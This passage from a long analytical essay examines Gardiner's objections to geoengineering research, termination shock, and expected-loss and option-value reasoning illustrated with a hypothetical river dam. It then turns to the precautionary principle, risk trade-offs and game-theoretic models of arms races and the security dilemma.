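Step 8 presents research as the only thing people can do now to help those who may face the choice. Gardiner fairly replies that there are alternatives, such as very cheap clean energy and a programme for climate refugees. The world has since tried the first of these, though not entirely by design. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that the cost of electricity from new solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023. Cheap clean energy may still prevent the emergency, but it did not spread fast enough to stop global emissions from fossil fuels reaching another record in 2024.

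Defenders of research can also support most of the alternatives. Crutzen wanted emission cuts, the burial of carbon dioxide and research on sulphur together. This challenge is therefore a serious objection to a plan that offers future people geoengineering research and little else. It is a much weaker objection to a modest research programme pursued alongside the other measures, except where the two compete for the same money or scientists.

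Gardiner further challenges the pessimism behind the argument. If politics is so broken that emission cuts, adaptation, clean energy and compensation all have no chance, he asks, why would anyone expect a modest, responsible programme of geoengineering research to succeed? Freiman's notes contain the natural reply that geoengineering requires less collective action than the alternatives, since one country could do it alone. That helps to explain why geoengineering might happen, but not why it would happen fairly. *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering (=GE) Really the Lesser Evil?*, a set of lecture notes on Gardiner's chapter, presents his point that changing the world's climate legitimately would require the agreement of the people affected, and that the inertia blocking emission cuts would probably block that agreement as well.

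Gardiner also gives a parody, which he calls the Survival Argument. If countries do not cut emissions, the world may fall into chaos, and my family may then have to choose between starving and fighting for food. Fighting is the lesser evil, but we will not be able to fight unless we prepare seriously now. So we should start, perhaps by buying guns, building a fortified camp and taking the children out of school to learn combat. Gardiner grants that this might turn out to be prudent, but thinks that devoting ourselves to it now would evade our responsibility to prevent the chaos.

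The lecture notes make a similar comparison with torture. Even if torture would be justified when it was the only way to find a nuclear bomb hidden in a city, it doesn't follow that the government should fund torture research and keep trained torturers ready.

The parody succeeds against the form of the argument, because steps 4 to 9 alone would justify preparing for almost any dreadful choice, however remote. The case for preparing therefore has to rest on how likely the choice is and how much harm the preparation does. But most of the absurdity in the Survival Argument comes from the scale of the response. A family that stored two weeks' food for the same reasons would seem sensible, and geoengineering research at the stage of computer models is more like storing that food than building a fortified camp. The comparison with torture is harder to dismiss, since a corps of trained torturers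 is dangerous even if the bomb never appears. Planes and trained crews ready to spray sulphur would resemble that corps more than a climate model does.

### What do the people who caused the emergency owe?

The "we" in the arm-the-future argument covers several generations. Most of the people who may have to choose between catastrophe and sulphur injection are not yet born, so they are not the ones failing to cut emissions now. Gardiner thinks this limits what research can accomplish morally, because someone who has wrongly put others in danger does not do enough by offering them an unpleasant way out. He gives the example of a man who lets his own child climb into a pond and then watches her struggle in the water. The man doesn't want to get his shoes muddy, and he knows that an older bystander, much further away and at risk of a heart attack, will jump in.

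On this view, the present generation might owe its successors a large compensation fund, or a safety net for people ruined by climate change or geoengineering. It might even have to try risky geoengineering on itself rather than leave the danger to others. None of this counts against research, or even deployment. The father in the example still ought to throw the bystander a rope, but Gardiner objects that he may then think he has done his share.

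Freiman accepts something similar for deployment. He mentions the philosopher Eric Mack's case of a hiker who may break into an empty cabin to avoid freezing but owes the owner for the damage. Freiman adds that the researchers need not be guilty of anything, since they may have campaigned for emission cuts, foreseen that they might lose, and worked on a backup.

Gardiner's chapter also suggests that some choices between evils mar a person's life even when they choose as well as anyone could. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, for example, a mother has to give up one child to the Nazis to save the other. Some people who believe such choices exist will be reluctant to consider geoengineering even as a last resort. Gardiner also raises the possibility, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, that a decent person would treat some options as unthinkable and refuse even to plan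 for them.

Freiman disagrees, arguing that if people really must choose between a catastrophe and less harmful geoengineering, they ought to geoengineer. He doesn't try to show that the choice will arise. He also rejects the appeal to the unthinkable, because people need to know the risk of *not* geoengineering before they can responsibly rule it out. His conclusion supports step 7 of the argument but does not resolve the doubts about steps 4 and 8.

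Svoboda takes a middle position. If the emergency were a true moral dilemma, in which every option is wrong, the people in it would have no moral guidance when they most needed it, even if one option would kill far fewer people than the others. Some philosophers accept dilemmas that people bring on themselves, for instance by making two incompatible promises. But the people facing a climate emergency would often not have caused it, such as a later generation or an island state that emitted hardly anything.

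Svoboda proposes agent-regret instead, the feeling Williams attributed to a careful driver who kills a child who has run into the road. The driver did nothing wrong, but we would think less of her if she felt only what an onlooker feels. Similarly, someone who rightly deployed geoengineering should still regret the harm it did and the failures that made it necessary. Svoboda contrasts this person with the "Satisfied Geoengineer", who picks the best option and thinks no more about it. Like Freiman, he leaves open the decisive question of whether geoengineering would in fact be the best option.

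The objection that some options should be unthinkable is the only one in this group that applies to research, because it rules out planning as well as acting. It is also the hardest to defend when the research is a computer model. In *Re-Thinking the Unthinkable*, the philosopher Preston (2011) found that traditional environmental ethics contains a presumption against geoengineering strong enough to make it nearly unthinkable, but he also considered the lesser-evil argument as a reason to suspend that presumption.

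### Termination shock

Injection masks warming without removing its cause. If the spraying stopped, the particles would fall out within a year or two and the masked warming would return quickly, an effect called termination shock. Its severity depends on how much warming the particles were masking at the time. Suppose the world would have warmed by 0.2 °C a decade for fifty years, and injection had masked all of it. If that 1 °C came back over ten years, the planet would warm five times as fast as it would have without injection, leaving farmers and forests far less time to adjust.

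Crutzen counted the ability to stop as a safety feature. If bad side effects appeared, operators could end the programme at short notice, and the atmosphere would return to its previous state within a few years. That is roughly true of a small trial, but stopping after decades of continued emissions would leave the climate far from its previous state, because the particles would disappear and the extra carbon dioxide would remain. Gardiner notes that programmes of the size under discussion might mask between 2 and 6 °C of warming, and that ending one would probably be worse than never having started it. People might therefore have to continue the programme for generations, whatever its side effects.

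In *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, Andy Parker and Peter Irvine (2018) argued that commentators had studied the damage a sudden stop would cause but neglected how likely one was. They considered events that might interrupt a programme, including terrorist attacks, natural disasters and political decisions, and concluded that fairly simple policies would protect against most of them. If the operators kept spare equipment, and a few powerful countries ran the programme by agreement, it should survive all but the most extreme catastrophes.

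The political theorist Catriona McKinnon rejected this reassuring conclusion in "The Panglossian politics of the geoclique", a chapter in a collection edited by Gardiner, McKinnon and Fragnière. She thought it depended on far too much confidence in global cooperation and lasting trust, and that planning should start from the worst cases.

Spare aircraft are a good safeguard against a bomb or a hurricane, but a poor one against a war among the countries that own the aircraft, or a government that stops because it blames the programme for a failed monsoon. Other powers could take over if they had the equipment and nobody attacked it. Historical frequencies are of little help in estimating the risk of interruption, because no comparable programme has ever existed. The amount of warming the programme masks is easier to control than the politics. Keith and Douglas MacMartin have proposed temporary,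 moderate use that responds to new information, which would leave much less warming to rebound if later governments kept to the limits.

Termination shock is an argument against deployment, especially without deep emission cuts. It would count against research only if research made deployment hard to avoid, as Gardiner fears when he writes about institutional momentum. In *The Desperation Argument for Geoengineering*, he later distinguished the conditions that would justify geoengineering from those in which it is likely to happen. A well-run programme with spare parts and a treaty may be justifiable, but the programme that is actually deployed may be worse.

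### Ventures, public money and bans

By 2025 the debate had spread beyond academia. In March 2024, after years of opposition, Harvard University cancelled a small experiment planned for the stratosphere without having released any particles. A year later Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including some small outdoor experiments. In October 2025 Stardust Solutions, a company founded in Israel, raised $60 million to develop its own reflective particle and the means of spreading it. The company said it would deploy only at the request of governments, but its investors stand to gain mainly if some government asks. This gives them a more direct incentive than the institutional habits Gardiner had described.

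Make Sunsets, an American start-up, has released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide without waiting for research, and has sold "cooling credits" to customers. The quantities were far too small to affect the climate. After the company launched some balloons from Mexico, the Mexican government announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments, and in April 2025 the United States Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from the company. The case shows that Keith and colleagues were right to expect someone to act without permission, although it was a pair of entrepreneurs rather than a state.

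Legislators in the United States have gone further than regulators. In 2024, Tennessee prohibited releasing substances to alter weather, temperature or sunlight, and in 2025 Florida made it a crime. Many supporters of these laws believed that aircraft were already secretly spraying the population, so the votes are poor evidence of what people think of the arm-the-future argument.

The most considered proposal for stopping early is an international non-use agreement, which Frank Biermann and colleagues set out in 2022 and several hundred academics have supported. Governments that joined would refuse to deploy solar geoengineering, ban outdoor experiments, deny patents, withhold public funding for developing the technology and oppose its adoption as a policy option in international bodies. African environment ministers called for such an agreement in 2023. That year, more than 100 scientists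 signed an open letter supporting research, including small field experiments, arguing that governments will need to know what the technology does before deciding whether to use it.

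## When is acting early worth its own danger?

Supporters of research on dimming sunlight and supporters of a ban agree on much of the science. They disagree about how likely the emergency is, how much the technology would help, what harm it would do and whether preparing it would make the emergency more likely. The same questions arise for any risky response, and it is easier to see how the answers combine if each quantity has a letter:

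- p is the chance that the problem arises if nobody responds.
- L is the loss if it arises and nobody has responded.
- e is the share of L that the response prevents.
- D is the expected harm of the response itself, including its cost, accidents and misuse.
- a is the amount by which the response raises the chance of the problem.

If the planners on the river do nothing, their expected loss is pL. If they respond, the chance of the problem becomes p + a, the loss if it comes shrinks to (1 − e)L, and they bear D whether it comes or not. Their expected loss is then:

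(p + a)(1 − e)L + D

Responding is worthwhile when this is less than pL. Multiplying out the brackets gives pL − peL + a(1 − e)L + D, and subtracting pL from both sides leaves the condition:

[p·e − a·(1 − e)]·L > D

The term p·e is the amount by which the response reduces the danger that would exist without it. The term a·(1 − e) is the danger that the response adds, minus the part of that danger it also offsets.

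Suppose the planners put the chance of a dam at 20% (p = 0.2), and call the loss from it 100. Rockets would prevent half of that loss (e = 0.5) and cause an expected harm of 5. If they don't affect the chance of a dam (a = 0), their benefit is 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10, which exceeds the harm, so they are worth having. They stop being worth having if p falls below 0.1, because the benefit is then less than 5, or if a rises above 0.1, which means that the rockets raise the chance of a dam from 20% to more than 30%.

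An expected harm as small as 5 could consist of a one-in-twenty chance of an accident with a loss of 100, as bad as the dam.

How much provocation the planners can tolerate depends heavily on how well the response works. A response that prevented 90% of the loss would be worth having even if it made the dam certain, since the expected loss would be 15 (10 from the dam and 5 from the response itself) instead of 20. A response that prevented 30% would be worth having only if it raised the chance of a dam by less than about 1.4 percentage points. The number a can also be negative, because the rockets might deter the upstream government. If they cut the chance of a dam to 10%, their benefit would rise from 10 to 15.

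The formula compares the rockets only with doing nothing. Suppose deep wells would prevent 40% of the loss and cost 2. If the chance of a dam is 20%, the expected loss is 0.2 × 60 + 2 = 14 with wells and 15 with rockets. The rockets are better than doing nothing if the chance of a dam is above 10%, but better than the wells only if it is above 30%.

### Waiting for a warning

The planners could also delay the rockets until they see signs of a dam. Suppose that 80% of dams are preceded by a warning, that there are no false alarms, and that rockets started after a warning prevent 40% of the loss instead of 50%. The probability of a dam with a warning is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the loss in that case is 60 plus 5 for the rockets. The probability of a dam without a warning is 0.04, and the loss is the full 100. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 0.16 × 65 + 0.04 × 100 = 14.4.

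| Plan | Expected loss if late rockets prevent 40% | Expected loss if late rockets prevent 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Never build rockets | 20 | 20 |
| Build them now | 15 | 15 |
| Wait for a warning | 14.4 | 16 |

Waiting is better in the first case, where late rockets prevent 40%, because the planners avoid the harm of the rockets in the 80% of futures in which no dam comes. Acting now is better in the second case, where late rockets prevent 30%, because a late start gives up too much protection. Both margins are narrow. In the first case, waiting loses its advantage if the warning comes less than about 71% of the time, or if false alarms lead the planners to build rockets in more than 15% of the futures without a dam. In the second, acting now loses its advantage if an early start makes the dam more than two percentage points more likely.

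Disagreements over whether to act now or wait are often about how good the warning will be and how fast a late response would be, both of which planners can improve.

### Option value

Waiting helps in this example only because the planners may learn something. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) applied the idea to decisions about nature in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Fisher (1997) gives the simplest version in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, where someone must choose whether to develop a piece of land now or decide later. The development is irreversible, and the uncertainty about its later benefits will disappear before the second decision.

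Suppose developing a piece of land brings a gain of 4 in the first period. In the second, it brings either a gain of 30 or a loss of 20, with equal chances, compared with leaving the land alone. An analyst who uses only averages expects a gain of 5 in the second period, 9 in all, and develops at once. Someone who waits gives up the 4 but will develop only if the news is good, so expects half of 30, or 15. Without the news, waiting would be worth only the average of 5. The difference of 10 is the option value.

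In general, the value of learning before choosing is the average value of the best choices people would make once informed, minus the value of the best single choice based on averages. Fisher shows that it is never negative and does not require the decision-maker to dislike risk. It can still be too small to justify waiting. For example, if development brought 12 in the first period, starting at once would be worth 17, while waiting would still be worth 15.

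The figures for the river show the same thing. If late rockets prevent 40%, planners who delayed with no prospect of a warning would do best to build late regardless. Their expected loss would be 17, which is 2 more than if they built now. The prospect of a warning lowers the loss to 14.4, so the option value is 2.6, more than the 2 that the delay adds. If late rockets prevent only 30%, the option value rises to 3, but the delay adds 4, so waiting is a mistake.

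Economists first established the rule that irreversibility favours delay only for cases where the choice is all-or-nothing or the benefits rise in proportion to the investment. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the rule holds more widely than people had recognised, but fails if people are very unwilling to accept less in one period for more in another.

The rule doesn't specify which action counts as irreversible. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, points out that the costs of a policy may be as irreversible as the benefits it protects, since equipment built for one purpose often has no other use. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein contrasts "wait and learn" with "act, then learn". Some greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, so he thinks it may be best to preserve later generations' choices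 by cutting emissions before anyone knows how bad the damage will be.

When both the problem and the response are permanent, waiting and acting early can each be defended as keeping an option open. Planners who wait can still choose never to have rockets, while planners who build them can still stop a dam. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein recommends that regulators buy an option to prevent irreversible harm later, but concedes that sometimes every choice risks such harm. The planners then have to ask how likely they are to want each option and what they would give up to keep it.

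Sometimes a small step keeps both options open for a while. If a desk study of rocket engines raised the effectiveness of a late response from 30% to 40%, it would lower the expected loss from waiting from 16 to 14.4. Waiting would then be better than building now if the study itself added less than 0.6 to the expected loss. That addition has to include the risk that Gardiner called institutional momentum. If the study had a one-in-five chance of leading to an arsenal that nobody would otherwise have built, with an expected harm of 5, that risk alone would add 1 to the expected loss and cancel the advantage of waiting.

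This arithmetic does not capture everything people mean by "irreversible". Sunstein notes that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because nobody can recover lost time. When environmentalists call the extinction of a species irreversible, they often mean that the species differs in kind from anything people might receive in exchange. He does not think this makes the species infinitely valuable. But a planner who records both a lost city and a failed harvest as a loss of 100 has made a moral judgement, which the planner cannot use the formula to check.

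### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties use the precautionary principle, a rule of thumb for uncertain dangers that roughly means "better safe than sorry". Its wording varies widely. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference, says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. The Wingspread statement, from a 1998 meeting of scientists, officials and activists, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity that may do harm.

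Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts weak versions of the principle, like the Rio wording. He says no sensible government demands certainty before it acts, but thinks the point is useful because companies sometimes demand certainty to avoid regulation. He objects to a strong version, which requires strict regulation of any possible risk that passes a low threshold of plausibility, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. He argues that this version "leads in no direction at all", because regulation and inaction both create risks. If a country bans nuclear power because of the chance of a catastrophe, it may burn more coal, which warms the climate. Long tests of new medicines protect patients from bad drugs, but some people die waiting for drugs that would have saved them.

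In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the philosopher Neil Manson identified three parts in the many versions of the principle: the kind of damage that triggers it, how much must be known about the link between the activity and the damage, and the remedy. He argued that if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require a remedy, the principle can also be used to argue against that remedy, because someone can nearly always describe a way it might lead to catastrophe too.

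In the river case, the strong version of the principle both requires the rockets, since a dam might starve the country, and forbids them, since they might start a war. Putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity seems to favour the critics, because only building the rockets counts as an activity. Defenders will reply that the rockets are the precaution, and the principle provides no way to choose between these descriptions.

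Its supporters have several answers. *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*, a post by the American advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform, rejects the suggestion that the risks on each side are always equal. It argues that if people can save energy instead of drilling for oil offshore, drilling risks catastrophe while saving energy carries no appreciable risk. This is a fair answer when such an option exists, as it would if wells could replace most of the river water, but it doesn't help when the only choice is between a dam and rockets.

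Another answer is to apply the precautionary principle only to catastrophes. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, supports special precautions against worst cases for three reasons. People sometimes fail to grasp how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is. Politicians put off measures that impose burdens now and bring benefits long after they leave office. And there is a difference between risk, where people can estimate probabilities, and uncertainty, where they cannot. Restricting the principle removes the paralysis when only one option could end in catastrophe, as when a country considers a sea wall that may be expensive but poses no catastrophic danger itself. Where the response could also be catastrophic, supporters of the narrower principle still have to compare the two dangers.

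Some philosophers avoid the objection by not treating the precautionary principle as a rule for choosing actions. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) distinguishes procedural versions, which set conditions on how governments should choose policies, from versions about what people should believe when evidence is incomplete. A rule that planners must publish their estimates of D and p together would be precautionary in the procedural sense, but it would not forbid anything.

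### Trading one risk for another

In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener called the danger a policy is meant to reduce the target risk, and a danger the policy creates or increases a countervailing risk. They wanted officials to examine both before acting, and to ask whether the two dangers were of the same kind and fell on the same people. Rockets might lower the risk of famine for the whole country while raising the risk of an explosion for the town beside the depot. Total risk across the country could fall even if the townspeople had never agreed to the exchange.

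Sunstein gives several examples of such trades. When the American Environmental Protection Agency tried to ban most uses of asbestos, a court pointed out that many of the likely substitutes were known to cause cancer. The agency's head later worried that the cost of removing arsenic from drinking water would force some local suppliers to close, leaving their customers to use private wells with even more arsenic. After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet Union relocated 400,000 people to protect them from radiation. One specialist he quotes thought officials should have weighed the harm that relocation prevented against the anxiety, depression and suicides it caused.

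These examples show that D is easy to overlook, since officials responsible for one danger may have little reason to look for another. They don't show that the original measures were wrong. Unintended benefits are easy to overlook too. Sunstein notes that some regulations reduce dangers they were not aimed at, just as wells dug as a precaution against a dam would also help in an ordinary drought.

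Graham and Wiener preferred what they called a risk-superior move, a measure that lowers both dangers at once. A treaty guaranteeing the flow of water would be one if the upstream country kept to it. Such a measure may not exist, but searching for one takes little effort, and a planner who has not looked cannot estimate well what the rockets add.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

The formula multiplies the probability of harm (p) by the size of the loss (L), so a large enough loss can offset almost any low probability. Sunstein thinks a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves very serious attention, though its expected toll is one death. He thinks a huge investment against a one-in-a-billion chance makes no sense unless the harm would be truly catastrophic. That exception covers the cases people argue about most. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about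 eight expected deaths. Someone who also counts 10 million billion people who might otherwise live in the future gets an expected loss of ten million lives.

Evidence from everyday choices suggests that people will pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster. Sunstein reports that most would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble's expected loss is slightly smaller, at $19.80. People buy insurance for the same reason. But fire insurance is a limited guide to risky early action on new technologies, because households know roughly how often houses burn down and buying insurance does not cause fires.

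Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) illustrates the difficulty with an unarmed mugger who asks for a man's wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. However unlikely the man thinks it is that the mugger will pay, the mugger can promise enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Anyone could exploit this reasoning by naming a large enough reward, so it must contain a mistake, but philosophers disagree about what the mistake is.

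One proposal is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero, so that a tiny chance of an enormous harm can't outweigh every other consideration. But any threshold is arbitrary, and small risks accumulate. A government that ignored 1,000 independent threats because each had only a one in 10,000 chance of happening would be ignoring an almost 10% chance that at least one of them would happen.

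Very low probability estimates are also hard to trust. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that the argument behind such an estimate may contain a mistake. Suppose experts calculate the chance of a disaster as one in a billion, but there is one chance in 1,000 that their reasoning is flawed, and the chance of disaster is 1% if it is. The overall chance is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times their figure. This is a reason not to dismiss a danger, including any danger from the response itself, because of a reassuring model.

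A very large L is also a weaker argument for the rockets than it seems. As L grows, a limited D stops mattering, and the response lowers the expected loss only if p·e is larger than a·(1 − e). If the response prevents half the loss, p must be larger than a. Suppose the chance of the problem is one in a million, and the response adds two in a million. The response then raises the expected loss, and raises it more the larger L is. Nobody can measure a difference of one or two in a million in the behaviour of a foreign government. So Hansson's test of alternative effects applies both to a supporter who appeals to the size of the loss and to a critic who imagines a remote route from the response to the end of the world.

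### When nobody can estimate p

Planners who cannot estimate p can still calculate how large it would have to be. Rearranging the formula shows that a response is worthwhile when p is greater than:

[D/L + a·(1 − e)] / e

The threshold for the rockets is 10% if they do not affect the chance of a dam, and 15% if they raise that chance by five percentage points. The threshold for the wells, which prevent 40% of the loss at a cost of 2, is 5%. People who cannot agree on a figure for p may still agree that it is above 5% and dig the wells, even if they disagree about the rockets. If plausible estimates run from 5% to 30%, more evidence about the neighbour's intentions would be valuable, because the estimates fall on both sides of the rockets' threshold. Long-range forecasts are often poor, but judging whether p is above or below a threshold is easier than estimating it precisely.

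This method still requires estimates of D, a and e, which may be just as uncertain. Some people therefore drop probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. The choice then depends on what the worst outcome includes, even if the expected harm from D is 5 in every case. If D is a certain harm of 5, the worst outcome with rockets is a dam that does half its damage, for a total of 55. That is better than the 100 without rockets, so the maximin choice is to build them. If D is a one-in-twenty chance of an accident that does 100 in harm, the worst outcome with rockets is both a dam and an accident, for a total of 150, so the maximin choice is to do nothing.

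Gardiner defended a limited use of maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), drawing on the philosopher John Rawls. He would apply it when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face alternatives that could have unacceptable outcomes. He would also consider only realistic possibilities, which excludes most invented catastrophes. Wells could meet these conditions if they guaranteed enough food. Rockets would not, because they guarantee no tolerable minimum, though a defender could fairly object that sometimes no option guarantees one.

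Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm leads to research, better evidence to public disclosure and strong evidence to controls. The planners could begin by digging wells and watching the gorge, allow engine tests if surveyors appeared, and build rockets only if the neighbour began pouring concrete. They would have to decide in advance what evidence would expand the programme and what would end it, and check that they would still have time to finish the rockets before the neighbour finished the dam.

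## How can preparing for a race start one?

When the anticipated problem is a rival's weapon, *a* in the formula, which is how much the response raises the chance of the problem, depends on how the rival reacts when it learns of the response. For more than seventy years, political scientists have debated how rivals react.

In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, Herz (1950) described how groups living side by side with no authority above them each have to worry about attack, so each gathers power. This makes its neighbours less secure, and they prepare for the worst in turn. Since nobody can ever feel entirely safe, the result is a "vicious circle", even if nobody wants a war.

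When one state acts to make itself safer, it makes another less safe and prompts it to respond in kind. Herz called this the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) notes that a householder can put bars on his windows without alarming anyone but burglars, but states often have no equivalent. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also cut off German trade. British ministers complained that Germany's new fleet could only be a weapon against them. Jervis thinks they were right about the fleet but often overlooked the threat their own navy posed to Germany.

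The dilemma is less severe when defending is easier than attacking, or when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, because states can then protect themselves without frightening their neighbours. In 1914 most European governments believed that attack had the advantage, so each had reasons to arm early and strike first. The war soon showed that trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. Jervis argues that if the governments had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. So a wrong forecast about military technology, shared by both sides, can make a war more likely.

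### Fear of the other side's fear

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the best-known example of mutual alarm in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

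Schelling tried to model how two sides' fears of attack could feed on one another, but his first attempts failed. Suppose peace is worth 1 to each side, striking first 0.5, being struck first −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Both sides know that each has a 20% chance of attacking by mistake or in a moment of madness. Planning to hold back is then worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so neither side attacks on purpose. Each can see that the other has reached the same conclusion, so thinking further about what the other expects does not add to the danger. If one side's chance of a mad attack rises above 50%, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first, expecting this, attacks too. The risk of war therefore either stays at its original level or becomes a certainty.

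Schelling did find a spiral when he assumed that two armed men acted on nerves instead of calculation. If each man's trigger finger becomes less steady as the other looks more frightened, every nervous movement raises the chance that one of them will fire. This suggests that mutual suspicion is less dangerous for calm rivals who understand each other's position than for frightened ones. But governments worried about a new weapon may be neither calm nor well informed.

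### Two games that look alike

Suppose both countries on the river could build rockets. If neither does, each gets a payoff of 4. If both do, each gets 2, because they have spent the money and are in more danger. A country that builds alone gets 3, since it has an advantage but has paid for rockets it did not need. The other country gets 0.

This is a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other, and races only if it expects the other to race. The name comes from Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them can leave to chase a rabbit.

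Suppose one government thinks the other will hold back with probability q. Holding back is then worth 4q to it, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. So holding back is better only if q is above two thirds.

If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, and the other values stay the same, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. The expected value of racing is now 2 + 3q, which is more than the 4q expected from restraint for every possible value of q.

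| Chance that the other side holds back | Value of holding back | Value of racing, if racing alone pays 3 | Value of racing, if racing alone pays 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.8 |

Suppose each government is 80% confident that the other will hold back, and then a false report of secret rocket factories lowers that confidence to 60%. In the stag hunt, both switch from holding back to building, so each gets 2 instead of 4. The report is a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense, since neither country would have built rockets without it.

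In the prisoner's dilemma, the same false report changes nothing, because both governments would have built rockets anyway. The race is still bad for both of them, but the report did not cause it. Anyone who accuses planners of inventing a race is therefore also claiming that the payoffs are not those of a prisoner's dilemma. Even in a stag hunt, the accusation is right only if the alarm moved a government's belief across the threshold. A report that lowered the belief from 80% to 70% would have made both governments more anxious without changing their decisions.

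Planners can also get the payoffs wrong by leaving out an option. In a footnote, Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the Persian-Afghan border. Its writer, W. G. Nicholson, considered what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, but did not mention the possibility that neither would build. He concluded that building was better on balance.

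The payoff for holding back alone matters as much as the payoff for racing alone. If shelters and spare bridges raised the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1, the threshold in the stag hunt would fall from two thirds to a half, and both governments would keep holding back after the false report. Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited most strongly drives the security dilemma. His example is the American argument over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

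Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is easier to sustain if the two sides expect to play many times. A government that breaks an understanding gains 1 in the first round (5 instead of 4) but loses 2 in every later round if its neighbour then races too. Restraint can last if each side can see what the other is doing and cares enough about later rounds. Jervis recommends inspections, and splitting one large bargain into many small ones so that a single betrayal does little harm. None of this helps if winning the first round would end the game.

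### How a 1% chance can spread

So far we have assumed that each government knows what the other wants. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2004) dropped that assumption. In their model, arming has drawbacks, which might include the expense, political trouble at home or less money for other uses. These drawbacks are larger for some governments than for others, and a government cannot observe how large they are for its rival. For a few governments, the hostile ones, the drawbacks are so small that they will arm whatever the rival does. All the others would like neither side to arm.

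Suppose, using invented figures, that a government loses 100 if it falls behind an armed rival, gains 0.5 if it alone has weapons, and has a cost of arming that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 50. Only a government with a cost below 0.5 is hostile, so the chance of meeting one is 1%. But a 1% chance of losing 100 is reason enough for a government with a cost of 1 to arm as well. Once such governments arm, the chance of facing an armed rival rises to about 3%, which is reason enough for those with a cost of 3. The chance continues to rise, to 7%, 15%, 31%, 62% and then 100%. The governments reason through all these steps before anyone has built a weapon. Each is then certain to arm, even though there was a 99% chance that its rival wanted no race.

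This differs from Schelling's result because the governments don't know each other's cost of arming. It also requires a particular spread of costs, with enough nearly hostile governments for alarm to spread to slightly less hostile ones. In general, the chance that a government's cost is c or less must be at least c divided by the loss from falling behind, for every value of c. If all the non-hostile governments in the example had costs above 20, a 1% danger would persuade none of them to arm, and both sides could hold back. Baliga and Sjöström add that the alarm cannot spread this way if everyone knows even one side's true preferences. A critic who cites the model against a real weapons programme therefore has to show that both governments' preferences are uncertain and that many governments are nearly hostile.

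Baliga and Sjöström found an arrangement in which talk alone prevents almost every race, even though every government, hostile or not, wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to claim to be peaceful. Before deciding whether to arm, each government calls itself a dove or a hawk. The peaceful majority say "dove", and the very tough falsely say the same. Fairly tough governments, which mainly want to do whatever their rival does, say "hawk" because they then know exactly what will happen next. If both governments say "hawk", neither arms. If one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both arm. If both say "dove", the peaceful ones hold back and the very tough ones arm.

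Talking works because the fairly tough governments have identified themselves, and alarm would otherwise have spread through them from the hostile few to the peaceful majority. If hostile governments are rare enough, the chance of a race falls from certainty to almost zero. Peaceful governments will still occasionally trust an impostor and be left unarmed against an armed rival, which no arrangement of this kind can prevent. The model also allows outcomes in which both sides ignore what they hear, so talking can prevent a race but is not guaranteed to.

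In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) uses a separate model of crises to conclude that an adversary's statements can change what a state believes about the adversary's intentions, even when the statements carry no penalty. But Baliga and Sjöström warn that talk does not help in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side already knows that the other will race.

### When restraint invites an aggressor

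In Jervis's spiral model, which applies the security dilemma to conflict between states, two states that want only security can still drive each other into competition and even war. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later article on his work, stresses that this can happen without either state being irrational. In the rival deterrence model, wars begin because nobody has frightened off an aggressor, so restraint invites attack. In the formula, a is positive in the spiral model and negative in the deterrence model.

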